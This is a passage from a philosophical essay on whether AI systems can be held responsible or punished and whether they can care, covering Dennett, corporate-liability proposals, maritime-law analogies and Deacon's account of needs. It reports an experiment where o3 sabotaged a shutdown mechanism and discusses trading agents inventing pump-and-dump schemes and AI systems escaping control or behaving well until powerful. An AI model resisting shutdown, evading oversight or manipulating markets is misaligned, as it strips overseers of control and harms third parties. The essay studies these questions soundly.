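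List also departs from Dennett on the intentional stance. Dennett sometimes wrote as if being an agent just meant being usefully predictable as one. For List, if we need to explain a system as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, much as a driving licence is evidence that you can drive but is not the ability itself. He also sets a stricter standard, and would not attribute free will to a chess computer, because we can explain its moves well enough by a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. Dennett was more generous, at least in crediting Deep Blue with figuring things out.

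List holds that free will alone would not make a machine morally responsible. He thinks free will is necessary for responsibility, but an agent must also be capable of moral thought. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but we don't hold them morally responsible. Dennett tied free will and responsibility more closely, because he thought the free will worth wanting was the kind that makes us responsible.

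List thinks AI systems lack moral understanding, so he would have engineers work on that. A robot with a thousand backups could acquire it as easily as a robot with none. Dennett would reply that responsibility is also a status, which society has little reason to grant to agents that penalties can't influence. List's conditions don't answer this, because they describe what goes on in the agent and not what we gain by holding it responsible. Answering Dennett on his own terms requires finding a penalty that can influence an AI system.

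### A company run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, think they have found one. They begin with a story set in 2030, in which your phone offers to speed up your internet connection and you agree. The AI agent doing the work makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to your door because your router has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist. The logs show that one copy approved the connection, but nobody will admit that it was theirs.

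The authors see two problems here. The first, which they call thin identity, is finding the human behind each AI system. The second, thick identity, is working out where one AI agent ends and another begins, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

Finding the human behind an AI system would not be enough. Relying on that has been compared to a legal system in which, when a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage, the law can punish Wal-Mart but not the employee. Wal-Mart should sometimes be held liable, for instance if it hired carelessly, but it can't watch every employee all the time. The employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it. Similarly, people delegate decisions to AI agents so that they don't have to supervise them. Agents trained to trade shares have come up with pump-and-dump schemes, which push up a share's price in order to sell at the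 top, without anyone asking them to.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It would work like this:

1. A human owner registers the A-corp and discloses that they own it. The A-corp can then hold property, make contracts, sue and face lawsuits in its own name.
2. The owner gives one AI system a master key, a secret piece of code that produces digital signatures nobody else can forge.
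3. That system can issue limited keys to others. One might allow purchases of up to $100, and another might allow its holder to look at network settings but not change them.
4. Anyone dealing with the A-corp checks the signature against a public registry, as a web browser checks that a site is genuine.
5. Whatever carries a valid signature counts as the act of the A-corp. It can't plead that one of its subordinate systems went rogue, because in law those systems don't exist.
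6. If the A-corp causes harm, a court takes its assets, including the money that pays for its computing power.

In the router story, investigators would trace the connection's signature through the chain of keys to one A-corp and its owner. They wouldn't need to decide whether the seventeen copies were one agent or seventeen.

The penalty is supposed to work on anything that pursues goals. An agent that wants to run a warehouse, discover drugs or book a flight needs resources, above all the computing power it runs on. If it can recognise this, it will avoid putting those resources at risk. Arbel and colleagues insist that the agent need not fear the penalty or mind the loss. They use "want" in a purely behavioural sense, and cite Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* among other books in support. They argue that if it is useful to predict a system by asking what it wants, it should also be useful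 to influence it by changing what it can get.

Dennett could hardly object to the method, which also offers a good answer to his point that a clever robot would disable an installed wanderlust. The robot would have good reason to disable it, since a wanderlust does nothing for its other goals. But nobody installs a need for computing power. That need comes with any goal that takes time to achieve, so a robot that stopped caring about computing power would also be giving up on the goal.

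The threat of seizing an A-corp's assets doesn't deter an agent whose goal can be achieved quickly. Suppose an agent wants only to book you a flight to Istanbul, and the cheapest way is to use someone else's credit card. Once it has booked the flight, a court can take everything the A-corp owns without depriving the agent of anything it wants. The threat works on a system that plans to be in business next year, but many AI agents exist only for the length of one task. The A-corp would therefore depend on longer-lived systems above these agents to control them.

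### Copies, owners and empty accounts

Dennett's objection about copies also bears on this proposal, though less simply than on dismantling. Arbel and colleagues explain the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But suppose both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then willingly confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty all her money before the court can take it, so only punishing them both would work.

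The right target depends on the copies' goals, which are very hard to determine. The A-corp is meant to make determining them unnecessary. All the copies inside one draw on the same assets, so a fine sets back any goals they share. A system that copies itself has to share its resources with the copy. Under this proposal, the system with the master key would probably share it only with systems whose goals match its own, since a rival could spend all the assets. A-corps that share the key with the wrong systems would go bankrupt, leaving those that act like a single agent.

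The problem of twins can recur with A-corps, however. Two A-corps might be run by copies with exactly the same goal, so bankrupting one would matter little if the other took over its customers. The paper replies that each new A-corp costs money to register and fund, and that AT&T hasn't split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But a system would need only one spare A-corp to dodge a penalty.

The size of the A-corp's account also matters. The proposal favours limited liability, the usual rule that a company's creditors can't pursue its owners for more than they have put in, with exceptions for fraud and for companies set up with too little money. The roofer tempted by a $10,000 deposit has a 50% chance of getting caught, so only a penalty of more than $20,000 would deter her. If an A-corp has $5,000 and has already moved the deposit out of reach, its expected loss is at most $2,500. A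 minimum level of capital would help, but it would have to be set separately for each kind of business, since the temptation is larger in banking than in roofing.

In a footnote, the authors admit that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take all the profits and wind up the company. They hope that owners will prefer to pay their AI systems a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on the systems' own goals. But if an owner empties the account every month, a fine takes nothing that the AI could have used. This is a version of Dennett's worry that someone, here the owner who receives the dividends, might waive a robot's vulnerability.

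Arbel and colleagues don't expect people to adopt A-corps willingly. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car didn't choose to deal with it, money launderers prefer partners that nobody can trace, and many honest businesses would rather not check. So they want the law to require AI agents to register before acting in public, and to make companies that deal with unregistered ones share the liability. A system that copied itself onto a hidden server would then struggle to buy computing power, because legitimate sellers would turn it away. Escape would be harder but still possible, since a capable AI system could presumably find some equivalent of the cash and accomplices that human fugitives rely on.

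The most serious worry is that an AI system will behave well only until it is powerful enough to get away with misbehaving. Owning property might help it reach that point sooner. Defenders of A-corps reply that a system doing well under the law has more to lose by breaking it, and that other A-corps would have reason to stop it. That seems right as long as no single system can overpower the rest. But to make AI systems punishable in this way, we would have to let them accumulate assets worth taking, and those assets would usually also help them resist punishment.

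### Do AI systems respond to penalties?

The proposal rests on a prediction about behaviour, so experiments could test it. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives, and they invite sceptics to try it, but they report no results. They do describe a related experiment on whether a model treats the end of its own run as something to avoid.

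Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models tasks on a computer that was due to shut down and recorded whether they interfered with the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers asked it to allow "the machine" to shut down instead of "yourself". Models that had already been resisting did so more when the researchers told them that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again.

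That last result is close to a test of Dennett's claim about backups. If dismantling matters less to a system that has copies elsewhere, then a system that believes it has none should try harder to avoid it, and these models did. The result also counts against the idea that AI systems are bound to be indifferent to what happens to them. The effect was fairly small, though, and depended on what the researchers told the models. The models had also learned from a great deal of human writing in which characters fight to stay alive, and they may have been following that pattern without having anything at stake. This might not matter for deterrence, since a threat that reliably changes behaviour deters whatever the reason. But a system that responds to the wording of a threat may respond differently if the wording changes, and courts need more dependable penalties.

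A better test would let agents earn money by cheating and vary the fine, the chance of detection and whether a copy could carry on the work. If Dennett is right, the fine should no longer deter cheating when a copy can carry on, but if Arbel and colleagues are right, it should still do so whenever the copies share one account.

### When there is no owner to find

Every A-corp has a human owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) worry more about AI systems that have none. They imagine a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does some harm, there is nobody to sue.

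A group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest holding AI systems to account in a way borrowed from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country, hidden behind a chain of shell companies. Courts therefore allow victims to sue the ship itself, which doesn't require anyone to believe that ships have minds. Officials can arrest the ship in port, and if no owner turns up to defend it, the court can sell it to pay the victims. The researchers suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI system's funds or "arrest" its software.

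Leibo and colleagues base this on a view of personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers for its own purposes and can split up, rather than a fact for philosophers to discover. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, mainly so that people would have duties towards it. An ownerless AI system might instead be given duties and penalties of its own, but no vote and no claim to welfare.

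Dennett also thought that a community grants the status of responsible agent, but only to agents capable of self-control. Leibo and colleagues drop that requirement and ask only whether granting the status would be useful. They take their definition of a person as a participant in a community from Haugeland, although he denied that computers could take responsibility for anything.

Their view of penalties is very close to Dennett's. Summarising earlier work by Salib and Goldstein, they write, "Absent property rights, AIs have nothing to lose." This makes having nothing to lose a consequence of the law, which legislators could change, whereas Dennett attributed it to what robots are like.

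The comparison with ships fails where Dennett would expect it to, because a court that seizes a program may hold only one of many copies. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare a system that clones itself under a new name to a "phoenix company", whose directors close it to escape its debts and open another the next day. People find it hard to change identity this way, because a face, fingerprints and old friends are difficult to replace. Leibo and colleagues argue that institutions would have to make it similarly hard for AI systems.

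One proposal for holding AI agents to account treats each agent as an individual. It would get a permanent identity that it can't transfer, put up a deposit that it forfeits if it misbehaves, and lose its registration after a serious offence. Other agents would then have to refuse to deal with it or face penalties, much as medieval courts declared people outlaws and left everyone else to enforce the sentence. Another proposal treats an agent as a member of a network. When it does harm, the agents that supervised it would lose some of their powers, its peers would go on probation, and any later systems that descend from it would come under suspicion.

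Punishing a person's family and colleagues for that person's offence would be a grave injustice. Punishing colleagues is less troubling if they are programs that can't suffer, and it makes cloning much less attractive because the clone inherits the bad name. Like the roofing robot whose 600 copies share a reputation, a robot in such a lineage would have more to lose with each extra copy.

All this depends on knowing which systems are related, and a system trying to escape its record would try to hide those connections. Leibo and colleagues would rely partly on the companies that supply the underlying language models to turn away agents without valid credentials, since these companies are few and easy to find. But a system running an open-source model on its own servers, just the kind that might outlive its owner, doesn't need those companies.

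A more modest proposal, for AI systems that have owners, draws on Roman law. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. AI agents could similarly carry registered capital or insurance. Either would compensate victims. Insurance is a weaker deterrent because the insurer takes the loss, unless an agent's premiums rise when it behaves badly and it needs that money for something else.

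Leibo and colleagues also point out that penalties have other purposes. Taking a faulty system out of service protects the public, and feedback from a penalty can lead to a better version. Neither purpose requires the system to have anything to lose. But such penalties don't make a robot's promise credible, which is what Dennett asked about.

### Machines that nobody can punish

Other philosophers reached Dennett's conclusion before he did, with a different argument. In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argued that its programmers and the officer who ordered it into battle could not be responsible, because they could not control what a truly autonomous weapon chose to do. The weapon could not be responsible either, because it can't suffer and so we can't punish it. Since a just war requires that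 somebody answer for such crimes, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's objection is about suffering and Dennett's is mostly about invulnerability, so they disagree about some machines. Sparrow would say that destroying a robot that has no backup and works single-mindedly towards a goal, but feels nothing, is no punishment. Dennett's argument gives no reason to think such a robot can't be punished, since it has a future to lose, at least if losing means failing to achieve its goal. Arbel and colleagues implicitly side with Dennett, because their penalties require only that a system have a goal that can be frustrated. A critic who agrees with Sparrow can accept that A-corps would deter AI systems and still deny that anyone had been punished.

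In 2016, John Danaher described a "retribution gap" that can arise when robots cause harm. Victims tend to want the culprit punished, but they may find that the robot is not a fit subject for blame and that its makers did nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher feared that people would respond by blaming scapegoats or would lose confidence in the law, though he saw that the gap might also give opponents of retribution an opportunity.

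Dennett opposed retributivism, so he would not have minded much that a robot can't suffer as it deserves. But he wanted punishment to maintain people's trust in one another, and the public might lose that trust if terrible harms went unanswered. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan has suggested punishing the robot anyway, because doing so could satisfy the victims' need for justice. This might comfort some victims, but it would not make the next robot behave, and victims might soon notice that the punishment was only ceremonial.

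### What the law allows

Lawmakers have considered giving AI systems their own legal status, but so far they have mostly moved against it. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they cause. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

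Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list, which includes bodies of water. Under these laws, a river could not be a legal person, as one is in New Zealand, and a court could not treat an ownerless AI system as a person in the way that Leibo and colleagues propose.

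The A-corp might survive such a law, because the legal person would be a company and not the AI that runs it. Corporate law could still be an obstacle, since Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations whose members govern them through software, and Arbel and colleagues think an A-corp would be only a modest step further. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a program could control an ordinary company even without a new statute. Lynn LoPucki, also a legal scholar, has argued that the law should forbid algorithms from running businesses at all, because the people most likely to want such a business would be criminals.

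## What it takes for a system to care: Dennett's later functionalism

A fine might deter an AI-run company even if nothing matters to the AI running it. Dennett's needs argument addresses the separate question of whether anything does matter to an AI. It holds that computers do not care because their parts, unlike neurons, never have to struggle for what they need.

The contract argument, that a robot can't make a credible promise because no penalty can hurt it, concerns a different property. Something can be easy to destroy and not mind, or mind a great deal and be hard to destroy. This table takes destruction as the penalty and sorts four cases:

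| | Cares how things turn out | Cares about nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying it would end it for good | An ordinary person | A machine with no preferences and no backup |
| Destroying it would cost it little | A person with weekly backups | A chatbot with thousands of copies, as Dennett would class it |

The person with backups has little to fear from being shot, but she still cares about her children and her work as much as anyone does.

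A machine with no preferences and no backup could be a weather station on a mountain that stores its only memory on site. A fire would destroy the station permanently, but threatening it with fire would be pointless. So if engineers made robots mortal, as Dennett thought they could, the robots would move from the bottom row to the top row but be no closer to caring, and their promises would be worth no more than before.

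Copying puts the chatbot in the bottom row. To put it in the right-hand column, Dennett needed the needs argument.

### Parts that never go hungry

When Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about, Dennett (2008) replied in *Competition in the brain* that he had been wrong about the simpler agents that make up the mind in his homuncular functionalism. He had originally pictured them as a committee with clear reporting lines, but had come to think that this picture suited computers much better than brains.

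Each part of a computer gets the resources it needs, almost regardless of how well it works. The power supply feeds every circuit, and a scheduler gives processor time to whichever program has the highest priority. A spellchecker that misses every error gets as much electricity as one that catches them all. Some systems make programs bid for processor time, but Dennett described even this as "an orderly queue, not a struggle for life". He joked that computers follow Marx's principle, since each part works according to its ability and receives according to its need.

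Dennett concluded that a computer "doesn't have to care", which is a weaker claim than that it doesn't care. People with large inheritances don't have to work, but some of them do. For animals, the difference between not having to care and not caring may be small, since evolution tends to remove traits that use a lot of energy and do nothing. But engineers can include features a system doesn't need, and a system might also acquire features nobody meant to give it. The needs argument therefore gives us reason not to expect caring in an ordinary computer, but doesn't prove that no computer cares.

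Dennett now believed that neurons live differently from most cells in the body, which are like sterile worker ants, doing fixed jobs with little competition. Neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, as their single-celled ancestors did, and the winners are those that connect to other cells more effectively and have more influence on what the brain does. Neuroscientists talk about dopamine and similar chemicals as currencies of reward, so Dennett asked what a neuron could buy with them, and answered that it could buy more influence in its networks.

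He didn't think this made neurons conscious. He wrote that if they are, then so is athlete's foot. They also aren't selfish in the way that cancer cells are, because they compete to stay active and influential rather than to multiply.

Only one sentence of the piece connects the struggle among neurons to anything we would normally call caring. Dennett suggested that the opposing pulls of our emotions, and the control they have over our minds, rest on a chemical economy that harnesses the neurons' competition. On Dennett's picture, when an animal is torn between hunger and fear of a predator near its food, the fear persists partly because the cells that sustain it benefit from doing so. No central program looks up the fear as a number and weighs it. The idea is interesting, but it is far from a theory of how a whole animal comes to care whether it gets eaten.

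### Neurons that have gone wild

Five years later, in *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, Dennett (2013) put the contrast more vividly. He had once been taken with the logical neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts invented in the 1940s, a simple switch that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. Networks of these switches can in principle compute anything a computer can, so it was natural to treat the brain as a computer and neurons as its switches. Dennett now considered this a dramatic oversimplification, because each real neuron is "a little agent with an agenda". He thought the parts of a laptop, if they are agents at all, are slaves that get fed every day and never work against the rest of the laptop.

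Dennett said he still championed the view that the brain is a computer, but one very unlike a laptop or an iPhone.

His boldest suggestion was that some human neurons have gone feral. Domestic pigs that escape recover the talents of wild pigs within a few generations, because breeding never removed the relevant genes. He said a small genetic change may have done something similar to our neurons, making them more adventurous than those of other species. He thought human culture might explain why, since it offers opportunities that no other animal's brain has had. The change would have made us creative and imaginative, but also susceptible to obsessions and delusions. A well-ordered mind would then be an achievement, which can break down when one coalition of neurons dominates the others.

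The needs argument has to rely on the more ordinary competition that Dennett described in 2008 and attributed to brain cells in general, not on feral neurons. If caring required feral neurons, and only people had them, then dogs would care about nothing, yet a dog plainly cares about its dinner and its owner.

Dennett acknowledged that much of this was guesswork. "I'd be thrilled if 20 percent of it was right," he said, adding that it would still have been fun to think about if he turned out to be wrong.

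### How much the brain's cells really compete

The best evidence that neurons have to work to survive comes from embryos. A developing animal makes far more neurons than it keeps, and in several of the most closely studied populations, about half die. A neuron meant to control a muscle has to reach it and take up a growth factor, a protein that the muscle releases in limited amounts. If the neuron doesn't get enough, it dies. Rita Levi-Montalcini and Stanley Cohen shared a Nobel Prize in 1986 for discovering growth factors, including the first one known to keep neurons alive.

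This is quite close to what Dennett had in mind, since the supply is limited and whether a neuron gets any depends on its success in making connections. But the culling happens mostly early in life. Most of an adult's neurons last for decades, and the blood brings glucose and oxygen to quiet regions as well as busy ones, though busy ones get more. In that respect the adult brain is more like the laptop than Dennett allowed. The losing neurons also run a genetic program that dismantles them in an orderly way, rather than simply starving. "Selfish" is an odd word for them, since this benefits the body and does nothing for the neuron.

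Dennett's own evidence was about adults. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich sewed two of a monkey's fingers together, and the areas of its cortex that represented the separate fingers shrank, which freed some of the cortex for other uses. When he removed the stitches, the areas soon returned to roughly their old size. In experiments by Alvaro Pascual-Leone, people who stayed blindfolded began to use their visual cortex for touch and reading Braille.

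Dennett said neurons are so eager to take on new work because they are unemployed. A neuron without work gets fewer of the chemicals it needs, so it loses the receptors for them and eventually dies.

A less dramatic explanation is that connections between neurons tend to strengthen when the cells on both sides are active at the same time, and to weaken when they aren't. Two fingers sewn together feel almost everything at the same time, so their areas of the cortex should change, and change back when the fingers are separated. This explanation doesn't require any neuron's survival to be at stake. The quick recovery of the monkey's map even suggests that the cells had been there all along.

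Neuroscientists call this process competition because active inputs take over territory from silent ones, but the word doesn't imply that neurons want anything. Geologists likewise say that one river captures another's headwaters. The experiments support the claim that a neuron's influence depends on what it does, but they give much less support to the claim that adult neurons are struggling to survive. If the first claim is the 20 percent that Dennett got right, a programmer could copy that part more easily than the rest.

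### Deacon's argument that purpose starts with self-maintenance

Dennett found a more general reason to take needs seriously in *Incomplete Nature* (2012), by the Berkeley anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Deacon wanted to explain how purposes and thoughts could arise from ordinary matter. He thought scientists had trouble explaining them because they involve things that aren't there, as when a fox hunts for a meal it doesn't yet have. The blog post *Deacon’s Incomplete Nature (con’t.)* (2012) quotes his definition of such phenomena as those "whose existence is determined with respect to an essential absence".

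In his Oxford talk of 2013, Dennett explained why the book bothered him. AI researchers had put off working out how a system could get energy, repair damage and reproduce, so that they could study thinking on its own. People working on chess programs, for example, don't worry about energy because it comes from the wall socket. Deacon argued that this shortcut leads to the wrong kind of architecture, one that is parasitic on the people who power and repair it. If he is right, engineers can't build the mind first and add the metabolism afterwards.

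Deacon's simplest model shows what he thinks is missing. It combines two chemical processes:

1. Some molecules speed up one another's production, so they multiply as long as they have raw materials. On its own, this process soon stops, because the molecules drift apart or use up whatever is nearby.
2. Molecules of another kind lock together into a shell, much as fats form a membrane. This process also stops on its own, when it runs out of loose molecules.
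3. Now suppose that the first process makes shell molecules as a by-product. They are most plentiful where the first process is going on, so the shell forms around it and holds the reacting molecules together.
4. If something breaks the shell, the molecules spill out, react with fresh raw materials and make a new shell.

Each process supplies what the other needs to keep going or, as Deacon (2016) later put it, the processes "reciprocally generate each other's critical supportive boundary conditions". Unlike a stone, which lasts only because it is hard, the capsule lasts because its parts do work, and those parts still exist to do it because the whole has survived. Deacon thinks that purposes first appear at this point, and that more elaborate ones developed from similar beginnings.

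The capsule is a theoretical model, and it is hard to believe it cares about anything. But it gives "need" a meaning that doesn't presuppose a mind. The reacting molecules need the shell in the sense that, without it, the process that produces them would stop. By contrast, a circuit in a laptop does nothing to bring about the electricity supply that keeps it running.

Dennett's review of Deacon's book, "Aching Voids and Making Voids", appeared in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* in December 2013, according to Tufts University's list. He divided thinkers about life and mind into an Enlightenment side, where he put Darwin, Turing and himself, and a Romantic side, where he put Haugeland and many other critics of mechanical accounts of the mind. He wrote that Deacon had led him to re-examine some of his fundamental working assumptions. But he took Deacon's question about needs more seriously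 than Deacon's answer, and had told his Oxford audience that he thought the book very important even though he didn't agree with it at all.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who spent much of his career arguing with Dennett, reviewed the same book for the London Review of Books. He was much less impressed and admitted that he had started to skip passages. He thought Deacon's account of feeling was circular. Deacon proposes that the work a system does against its own resistance to rapid change is "experienced as the intensity of emotion". Fodor replied that this assumes what needs explaining, which is how anything can be experienced as anything.

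Fodor was also suspicious of the idea that complex wholes have powers that don't reduce to those of their parts. An army can overrun a country when no single soldier can, but the army is just the soldiers taken together. He thought that thoughts' causal connections to the world would better explain how they can be about things. A computer can't think about the weather, but perhaps a robot could, if its computer were properly embedded in the robot and the robot in the world.

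Dennett could agree about the army, because he never claimed that a mind does anything beyond what its parts do when they are organised in the right way. The charge of circularity is a bigger problem for Deacon than for Dennett, who thought that once you have explained everything a feeling does, there is nothing left to explain. Fodor's robot example doesn't refute the needs argument. A robot vacuum cleaner has many causal connections to the furniture and may even represent it, but nobody thinks it cares whether the carpet is clean.

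Fodor made a better point almost in passing, when he doubted that explaining minds requires a lot of thermodynamics. We observe goals and feelings in whole people and animals, and he found nothing in Deacon's book to show why explaining them should require such a low level of physical detail. A functionalist who borrows from Deacon has to say which of the low-level details matter, and why.

### Why a machine could still care

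The 2017 book brought these ideas together. Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, summarises the book in his abstract *Desire homuncularism* as suggesting that genuine minds need parts with their own simpler forms of caring and agency. His March 2026 CV lists the abstract as a talk at the University of Hong Kong in spring 2025. He has since given talks, one with Rosa Cao, about agents that "give a damn", Haugeland's phrase for what computers don't do.

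Dennett could describe simple things as having purposes without crediting them with much of a mind. He compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks like one. There are reasons for the shape of both, but "the termites didn't have those reasons", as the review in Prospect quotes him. Similarly, there can be a reason for a neuron to seek out connections even though the neuron doesn't know it. In October 2020, Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin extended this idea to living cells generally in "Cognition all the way down", published in the online magazine Aeon.

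None of this commits a functionalist to thinking that only living things can care. The strongest version of the functionalist view, which Dennett never put in quite these words, is that caring depends only on how a system is organised. A system cares about something if what happens to that thing changes what the system's parts can get and do, and if these changes drive the whole system to pursue or protect it. Any machine with this organisation would care, whatever its parts were made of, and a brain that lost it would stop caring.

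The 2008 text supports this reading, because Dennett blamed the computer's "internal economy", which a designer can change, rather than its silicon. His Oxford talk also supports it. One of his examples of fierce competition was the floor of a stock exchange, where traders screamed at one another over every share. He called this a computational process and pointed out that computers were already replacing the traders. If software can compete in their place, the competition doesn't depend on biology.

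Suppose a programmer removes the scheduler that gives every program processor time. Programs now have to earn credits by being useful to one another and spend them on processor time, and any program that runs out of credits is deleted. Deacon could object that this is only a game, because the hardware still gets its electricity from the wall. But processor time is limited, so a program that loses really does stop running. Babies also depend entirely on others for food and protection, and they care very much about getting them. A functionalist has no good reason to insist that a machine find its own electricity before anything can matter to it.

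The programmer has built needy parts, but it doesn't follow that the whole system cares. It is much less clear what else the parts would have to do for it to care.

### From needy parts to a caring whole

Petersen argues for the most radical part of the view, that a whole can't genuinely care unless its parts do. His first argument compares a stereotypical corporation with a volunteer club. The corporation keeps pursuing profit as before when it replaces an employee, but the club's goals shift when it gains or loses a member, because they come from what the members want. He places the club's goals on the members' Pareto frontier, the set of options where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

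Petersen thinks that genuine minds are more like a walking club than like the corporation. If some members love steep hills and others mainly want a good pub at the end, the club will choose routes that offer a reasonable amount of both. If most of the hill-lovers leave, the walks get flatter without anyone issuing a new policy. The club's goals consist of its members' goals, whereas the corporation uses its employees to pursue a goal that they needn't share.

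Petersen's second argument is that some goals are tied to the world more firmly than others. A corporation that wants only profit could be satisfied by false numbers in a spreadsheet. To fool the walking club, you would have to fool both the members who want hills and the members who want beer. AI researchers call a related problem wireheading, in which a system raises its measure of success without doing what the measure was for. Petersen thinks that AlphaGo's desire to win is thin, like the corporation's desire for profit, however rich its model of the game, and that the same may be true of language models. He quotes the philosopher Keith Frankish, who calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot but don't really want anything.

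The comparison with a club works better for some parts of a person than for others. Changes in your hormones or damage to a region of your brain can alter what you want, but neurons die throughout your life without noticeably changing your goals. In this respect a single neuron is much more like an employee than a club member, which is awkward for a theory that began with the neediness of single neurons. The argument about fooling a system has a similar weakness, because having several goals protects a system only if it checks them in different ways. If every member of the walking club relies on the same website to choose a walk, one false page could fool them all.

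Requiring everything that cares to have parts that care also leads to an infinite regress, because those parts would need caring parts of their own. Deacon's model stops the regress with two chemical processes, neither of which has a purpose on its own, so purpose can come from parts that have none. If this can happen with molecules, anyone who denies that it could happen with transistors has to explain why. This objection only partly applies to Petersen, because he claims that complex desires must be built out of simpler ones, and the capsule has nothing like a complex desire. The case against him therefore rests mostly on the corporation and the club.

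Having needy parts is not enough to make a system care. Trees in a forest compete for light, and those that lose may die, but the forest doesn't care about anything. Two of Dennett's own examples show the same thing. The traders on his stock exchange had livings to earn, but the exchange itself didn't mind whether prices rose or fell. In the 2013 Edge talk, Dennett borrowed the computer scientist John Holland's example of New York City, which satisfies an enormous variety of wants without having to want anything itself. You can always find gefilte fish or sushi there because thousands of people are trying to make a living, even though no official makes sure that supplies get through.

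So the parts have to combine into something that acts as one. Dennett's earlier work makes it difficult to say what that something is. In *Saving the Baby*, Ismael (2006) describes his view as one on which the mind is like a termite colony, whose activity looks purposeful from outside, and the self is a convenient fiction that corresponds to nothing inside. If there is no self, it seems odd to ask what it cares about. Dennett's best answer is the intentional stance. A mother cares about her daughter if treating the mother as caring picks out a real pattern in what she notices, fears, remembers and gives up. The forest has no such pattern. But this answer relies on what the whole system does, so it makes the neediness of the parts seem less important. At most, their neediness would help explain how the pattern arises.

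A replacement test suggests that a system doesn't need parts with needs of their own in order to care, either. In 2008, Dennett still insisted that a machine could replace an individual neuron. Suppose surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a device that sends the same signals in the same circumstances and withdraws its connections whenever the old cell would have lost them. But the device runs on a battery that never fails, so it doesn't need anything. If they gradually replace all her neurons this way, she will go on pleading for her daughter and making sacrifices for her. On Dennett's version of functionalism, a detail counts only if it affects the system's activity somewhere. Whether her cells could starve no longer affects it, so she still cares, though none of her parts has anything to lose.

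A defender of the needs argument could reply that each device would have to track how well it was doing in order to withdraw its connections at the right time. Perhaps this tracking amounts to a need. But then a need is just a quantity that rises and falls with a part's success and changes what the part does next, and programmers could easily supply one.

*Desire homuncularism* reaches a similar conclusion. Petersen reports, "to my surprise and chagrin", that there may be some truth in the naive idea that AI systems can't have minds because they aren't alive. But he adds that the requirement is "functionally specified", so a machine could in principle meet it.

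After the replacement test, Dennett's remaining claim is that a part's influence must depend on how well it does. The programs he had in mind in 2008 mostly didn't meet this requirement, since they did what a programmer had written. A language model meets it at least partly, because training strengthens the connections that help the model predict text or please people and weakens others. Those connections usually stay fixed after training, but different parts of the model still gain and lose influence over the next word as a conversation goes on. Dennett never specified how deep the competition among parts has to go, or how long it has to last, before the whole system cares about the result.

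## The case that Dennett conceded the phenomenologists' point

A phenomenologist would deny that a programmer can give a program a need by adding a quantity that rises and falls. Dreyfus took this objection from Heidegger, who warned that if you picture the world as a set of meaningless facts, any values you attach to them are only more meaningless facts. Storing the number 7 under the label "hunger" doesn't explain why 7 should matter to the program.

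Some of Dennett's readers think he came round to the phenomenologists' view without admitting it, or perhaps without noticing. After decades of defending the possibility of thinking machines, he came to argue that computers don't have to care. Dreyfus, Haugeland and their allies had been saying since the 1970s that computers lack needs and don't care. They had several reasons, though, and Dennett came closer to some than to others.

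### Why more facts would not help

In the 1960s, students from MIT's AI laboratory would come to Dreyfus's course on Heidegger and tell him that philosophers had spent two thousand years in their armchairs without understanding intelligence. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls his surprise at how much AI researchers had learned from philosophers, including Hobbes's claim that reasoning is calculation and Descartes's claim that the mind works with representations of the world. He suspected that the researchers had inherited the philosophers' mistakes too.

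Marvin Minsky, who ran the laboratory, expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to give a program common sense. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which facts are relevant. Suppose a robot has stored a million facts about a kitchen, and someone opens the window. The fridge is still where it was, but the soup may be cooling and the recipe may have blown off the table. The robot has to decide which of its facts to update, and it doesn't have time to check them all. AI researchers call this the frame problem.

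Minsky proposed giving the program descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts that normally matter in each. Dreyfus replied that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would require another description, and so on without end. If a child at the party starts choking on a grape, the party description no longer fits the situation, but it may contain nothing that would let the program detect this.

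The child's father cares about the child, so he hears the cough and stops noticing the cake without searching through descriptions. Dreyfus thought that people's needs and concerns organise a situation before they start to reason about it, and he titled a chapter of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) "The Situation as a Function of Human Needs". In the introduction to a later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he wrote that programmers who relied on facts and rules would have to write down everything it is like to be a human being, including our interests, feelings and bodily skills, which he thought was hopeless.

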